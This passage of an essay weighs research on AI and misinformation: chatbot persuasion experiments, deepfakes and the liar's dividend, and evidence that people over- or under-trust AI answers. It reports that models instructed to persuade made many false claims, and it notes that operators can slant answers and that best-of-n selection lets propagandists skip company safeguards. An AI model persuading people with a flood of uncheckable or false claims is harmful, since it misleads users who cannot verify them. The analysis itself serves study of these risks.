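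Simon, Altay and Mercier credited journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals with keeping misinformation rare and never claimed that individual judgment would be enough, so their forecast is less secure where these institutions weaken. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that officials and others said cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry had declined before the midterms. Chatbots only partly make up for this decline. In tests by the Brennan Center, where Ahmed works, they consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even their own.

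### Persuasion by chatbot

The 2023 paper mostly covered content that people read or watch. Its only mention of chatbots that befriend people and then misinform them was a speculative footnote. Evidence on conversations with chatbots has since become the most serious challenge to the claim that mass persuasion is hard.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it with a model. The researchers told the model which side to argue and which of eight strategies to use. The experiments covered 707 issues and included a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

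The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points towards the model's side. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

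| Change to the model | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, with different training by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the reply most likely to persuade (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, rather than just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring to the participant | 0.4 |

The small effect of tailoring is good evidence for what the three had said about personalization. Information was more persuasive, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Telling a model to appeal to the participant's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Picking the best reply also raised a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore do without the large companies'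 models and their safeguards.

Across all the conversations, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its accuracy from 78 to 62 percent. On average, models made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16 percent were inaccurate. In the most persuasive settings, they made 22.1, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, so the number of false claims per conversation rose from about one to between six and seven. The false claims seem to be a by-product, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

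Altay replied on the podcast that the researchers paid participants for their attention and instructed the models to persuade, neither of which is normal outside an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would choose to sit through such conversations. But participants could stop after two turns for the same fee, and on average they stayed for seven. The instructions aren't very reassuring either, because anyone who runs a chatbot can write them.

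A field trial could settle much of this. A campaign would advertise a chatbot to a random half of a list of voters, without paying them to use it, and survey everyone on the list weeks later, including those who ignored it. If 2 percent of the invited voters talked to it and moved by 10 points, the average shift among those invited would be 0.2 points. That would support Altay's view, but the calculation changes if people seek out a chatbot themselves. In a survey reported by Xinhua, one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. Political groups on the left and right now study how to influence models' answers about candidates, so researchers should also test whether slanted answers to ordinary questions change votes.

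Facts persuaded people more than psychological techniques did, as Mercier's account of open vigilance would predict. But his best examples of persuasion by argument are logic puzzles, where listeners can verify each step. Someone who hears 22 claims about immigration or hospitals in a nine-minute chat can check almost none of them. Participants seem to have responded to how much evidence the model offered without noticing how much of it was wrong. This suggests that people are open to reasons, as Mercier says, and that a machine can exploit this openness by supplying more reasons than they can check.

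True claims may still have an advantage over false ones. Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which a chatbot weakened belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones. The British experiments cannot show whether this holds more widely, because they mostly concerned policies, where neither position is simply false.

### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also do harm without fooling anyone, because liars can dismiss real evidence as AI-made. This advantage is called the "liar's dividend". A politician caught on tape can call the recording a fake, which gives supporters who want to believe him an excuse to do so.

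Altay answers that this depends on politicians' willingness to lie, not on AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before today's AI tools existed. Altay expects the excuse that real evidence is fake to work mainly on people who already trust the politician, and to damage the reputation of those who use it. Simon and Altay accept that the risk is real and cite limited evidence that the tactic can work, but they doubt AI adds much to it. Altay called this an empirical question and said he may be wrong.

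Generative AI can damage trust even when no one uses it to lie. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry voters will start doubting what is real. Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment in which participants who saw one deepfake found all types of media less credible, even after learning it was fake. The researchers did not follow up, so the effect may have been brief.

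This is a harm of under-trust, or rejecting what is true, which Williams, Mercier and Altay consider a bigger problem than gullibility. In their model, a small rise in under-trust can do as much harm as a large rise in gullibility. If misinformation is 5 percent of the news and deepfakes become so good that people believe all of the misinformation instead of 30 percent of it, the score falls by 3.5 points. A drop of 3.7 percentage points in the acceptance rate for reliable news would lower the score by the same amount.

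The defense they rely on against deepfakes could contribute to that drop. If people believe recordings only from sources they know, they will reject a stranger's genuine video of a crime along with a stranger's fake. Altay accepts that it may become harder to trust unfamiliar sources, though he thinks people will manage. Established outlets might benefit, but witnesses and small publishers with true stories and no reputation would lose out.

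## Do people trust AI answers too much or too little?

Chatbots usually answer people who have asked a question and don't know the answer, whereas deepfakes and influence campaigns reach people who didn't ask for them. Williams, Mercier and Altay's argument about news implies that, if chatbots are mostly right, people lose more by ignoring them than by believing their mistakes. But recent experiments suggest that people accept wrong answers from AI far more readily than they do false news.

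### What the three have said about chatbots

Williams calls LLMs a "technocratising" force, a word that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to his March 3, 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. He argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public, and that LLMs are moving some of it back. He attributes this partly to commercial incentives. Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026) quotes his point that AI companies hope to profit by putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". Partisan or misleading answers would work against that goal, and dangerous ones could bring lawsuits.

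Williams also thinks that LLMs explain expert opinion better than experts do. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, he argues that LLMs can answer each person's questions without getting tired and don't talk down to anyone. This follows from his view that people resist experts partly because accepting their advice feels humiliating.

Williams expects only a modest effect, because most people pay little attention to politics. He thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do much more to reduce right-wing populism. He also grants that experts are often wrong and that LLMs might make opinion less diverse. Hvylya reports his comparison with the journalist Walter Lippmann, who proposed a century ago that "intelligence bureaus" should gather facts for citizens and policymakers. Lippmann trusted experts too much, and Williams accepts that this problem remains.

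On the Conspicuous Cognition Podcast, Williams said that a single answer from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on a political issue is much better than what the average voter, pundit or politician offers. Altay agreed, saying that hallucinations, the falsehoods that LLMs state with confidence, must be compared with the errors of other people, television and social media. He expects chatbots to do well in that comparison. He added that most regular users know that chatbots are sometimes completely wrong. But these users may still fail to spot the mistakes.

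Mercier does not appear to have said publicly whether people trust chatbots' answers too much or too little. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he knew little about LLMs but guessed that their benefits for public information would outweigh the harm. He also thought the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade many more readers if he could talk to each of them and answer their objections, which a chatbot can do.

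Mercier also said that trust ultimately depends on who vouches for a claim and whose reputation suffers if it is false. This is less encouraging for chatbots, because although an AI company has a reputation to protect, no author or editor has checked the particular answer a user receives. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys how people judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge.

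### Who controls the answers

John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times has used American survey data to make a case similar to Williams's. He found that chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions. Grok nudges them towards the center-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudge them towards the center-left. Their answers almost never supported claims that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism.

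*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the British political blog From Arse to Elbow, objects to this hopeful view. It points out that the chatbots' leanings match their owners' preferences, and argues that talk of consensus serves to push aside dissenting views, some of which will turn out to be right. It also argues that moderate views and expert views are not the same. For example, the media undermined the expert consensus on climate change by giving skeptics equal time for the sake of balance.

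The point about owners does more damage to Williams's argument, because he already accepts that experts can be wrong. His argument depends on companies continuing to want accurate answers. If one company stopped wanting them, it could change what millions of people are told all at once. Roper doubts that AI companies care as much as news organizations about holding the powerful to account. He notes that Google has begun testing its own headlines on publishers' articles, which could make trusted sources appear to say things they didn't.

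Agreement can also help a government mislead the public. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) shares some of Williams's optimism but describes American television in the 1960s, when about 90 percent of viewers watched one of three evening newscasts. These programs relied heavily on official sources, and the trust they created helped the government wage a war based on lies.

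*AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy uses too narrow an idea of democracy. Researchers focus on careful deliberation, often among citizens chosen by lot, when they should ask how AI affects the lasting groups through which people act together. The paper predates Williams's essay, but the same objection applies to him. Someone who gets an accurate answer about housing policy from a chatbot still hasn't met the neighbors who share her problem.

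This means that the accuracy of chatbots depends on decisions users cannot see, but not that chatbots are now less accurate than the alternatives.

### Evidence of under-trust

Some of the evidence that people underrate AI comes from Altay. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), he and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the label "AI-generated" on 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labeling a headline "false". Participants assumed that AI had written the labeled headlines without human supervision, so their doubts were partly a reasonable response to a vague label.

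Professionals can also be too reluctant to use good advice from AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues showed radiologists an AI system's predictions about chest X-rays. The radiologists gave these predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, which is consistent with egocentric discounting. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues had 50 doctors work through difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those who could not scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions, and others may not have known how to use the tool well.

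People with firm opinions do sometimes listen. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated all but one true.

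Boissin, Costello and colleagues later found that such conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, 2025). So the arguments seem to matter more than any special authority people give to machines.

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Altay and his colleagues ran a similar study in which French participants chose questions about Covid-19 vaccines and read a simple chatbot's prepared answers. Five minutes of this improved their attitudes to vaccination. Brand and Stafford found a similar improvement among British people who had been opposed or neutral in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (2022). But attitudes improved just as much among participants who read the same questions and answers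 in random order. This is some evidence against Williams's idea that LLMs persuade people by answering their individual questions, although the prepared answers were much less flexible than an LLM's.

### Evidence of over-trust

Much of the case that people trust AI too much comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 participants. The experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

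In the first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles. About two-thirds of them could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its correct answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

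People without the assistant solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They were also about 12 percentage points more confident, although around half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean that people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny.

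The second experiment is relevant to Mercier's prediction that tired or distracted people become stubborn rather than credulous. Participants who consulted the assistant followed 67 percent of its correct answers when they had 30 seconds per puzzle, and 80 percent when they had unlimited time. They followed 72 percent of its wrong answers with the time limit and 75 percent without it. As Mercier would expect, time pressure did not make people more credulous, but it did not make them noticeably better at rejecting bad advice either. Some of the drop may come from people who ran out of time.

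In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They followed 58 percent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 80 percent in the control group, and they followed slightly more of its correct answers than the control group did. This suggests that people can be more careful when they have a reason to be. Because these participants received both money and feedback, it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement, and users rarely get such quick feedback in daily life.

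Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people still admit ignorance when AI offers them an answer. They asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details rarely appear in online text, and the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

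In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent but raised the average confidence rating from 30 to 76. Paying people 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one made them consult the AI slightly less often. It raised their share of correct answers to 17 percent, but people without AI reached 33 percent under the same incentives. When the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, people almost stopped saying "I don't know".

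Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that, and if chatbots had usually given them good answers before, it was reasonable to trust one on a film question. The experiments are stronger evidence that people cannot recognize wrong answers than that they are foolish to consult a chatbot.

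This weakness is compatible with Mercier's account of open vigilance. People check a message against what they already believe, and most people have no beliefs about the uniform in a film they barely remember. Participants with no view on a film therefore had nothing to weigh against the AI's answer, whereas the radiologists had formed their own opinions and gave the AI too little weight.

Chatbots may also weaken the other check, which is trust in the speaker. A person who can explain a drug interaction fluently, patiently and in detail has probably studied the subject. An LLM can write just as fluently when it is wrong. People may therefore accept its wrong answers, even if it doesn't intend to deceive them, because the signs they rely on no longer help them tell good answers from bad ones.

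This is still a hypothesis, and people do keep some vigilance. They can be less willing to follow an LLM's moral advice when it gives bad reasons. Researchers could test the idea by giving people fluent and clumsy answers that are equally accurate. If the idea is correct, people should accept more of the fluent answers, by the same margin whether the answers are right or wrong.

### Stated trust and reliance

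Survey questions about trust can make people look more cautious than they are. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Only 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems, yet about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking it.

These answers are compatible. Someone asked about "AI systems" may think of software that screens job applicants or diagnoses cancer, and still let a chatbot summarize a report. Stated trust does help predict who relies on AI most. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who expressed more trust in AI consulted the assistant more often and followed more of its wrong answers. But a survey cannot measure how many wrong answers even a distrustful person would accept.

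### How often must AI be wrong for over-trust to cost more?

Which error is more common depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let e be the share of its answers that are wrong, T the share of correct answers that people accept and F the share of wrong answers that they accept. People then reject a correct answer in (1 − e)(1 − T) of cases and accept a wrong one in eF of cases. If both errors do equal harm, over-trust costs more than under-trust when

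e > (1 − T) / (1 − T + F)

The table shows the results of this formula for the 2022 news simulation and the three puzzle experiments. The puzzle figures cover only cases where participants consulted the assistant.

| Setting | T | F | Over-trust costs more if e exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2022 simulation | 60% | 30% | 57% |
| Puzzles, first experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 8% |
| Puzzles, unlimited time | 80.3% | 74.6% | 21% |
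| Puzzles, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | 31% |
| Puzzles, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 13% |
| Puzzles, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 12% |

Gullibility would become the more common error for news only if more than half of all stories were false, but for AI answers the threshold is an error rate between 8 and 31 percent. Based on the figures from the first experiment, people using an assistant that is wrong 5 percent of the time reject about 7 correct answers in every 100 and accept 4 wrong ones. If the assistant is wrong 20 percent of the time, they reject about 6 correct answers and accept 16 wrong ones.

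The threshold can fall even when judgment improves. Rewards and feedback reduced both kinds of error, but reduced the rejection of correct answers by a larger proportion, so the threshold fell slightly. The comparison with news is also rough, because the wrong puzzle answers were tempting, while many of the false headlines in news experiments were easy to recognize.

Error rates vary among chatbots. Step 3.5 Flash failed on nearly all the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right, but all three failed on the hardest question. In the British persuasion experiments, a larger share of the models' claims were false in the most persuasive settings. When people ask a good model about well-documented facts, trusting it too little is therefore probably a more common error than trusting it too much. Trusting too much becomes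 more common with obscure details, weaker models and chatbots whose operators want to persuade.

Published "hallucination rates" can be misleading here, because some count wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, answers 5 wrongly and declines to answer the other 5. Its hallucination rate by this measure is 50 percent, but only 5 percent of its responses are wrong.

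Most importantly, the formula leaves out that the two errors rarely do equal harm. If accepting a wrong answer is 10 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, F counts 10 times as much, and the threshold in the first experiment falls from 8 percent to about 1 percent. That ratio might be realistic for a question about the dose of a medicine, but neither error matters much for a question about a film.

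The formula also leaves out how well people would have done without AI. In the first puzzle experiment, people with access to the assistant solved 71.0 percent of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, while people on their own solved 45.8 percent. If these figures held at other error rates, access would improve accuracy as long as fewer than 64 percent of the assistant's answers were wrong (71.0 − 39.5 × 0.64 ≈ 45.8). This supports Altay's insistence on comparing AI with the alternatives, because people can accept many wrong answers and still do better than they would have alone. The advantage would be smaller for people who were already good at the puzzles.

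Finally, the formula treats each mistake as separate, but people who use the same model can all receive the same wrong answer. If someone checks a chatbot's claim with two friends, both may agree because they asked the same chatbot. Mercier acknowledges that people often fail to notice when several informants share one source, and this would be easier to miss if many people used the same few models.
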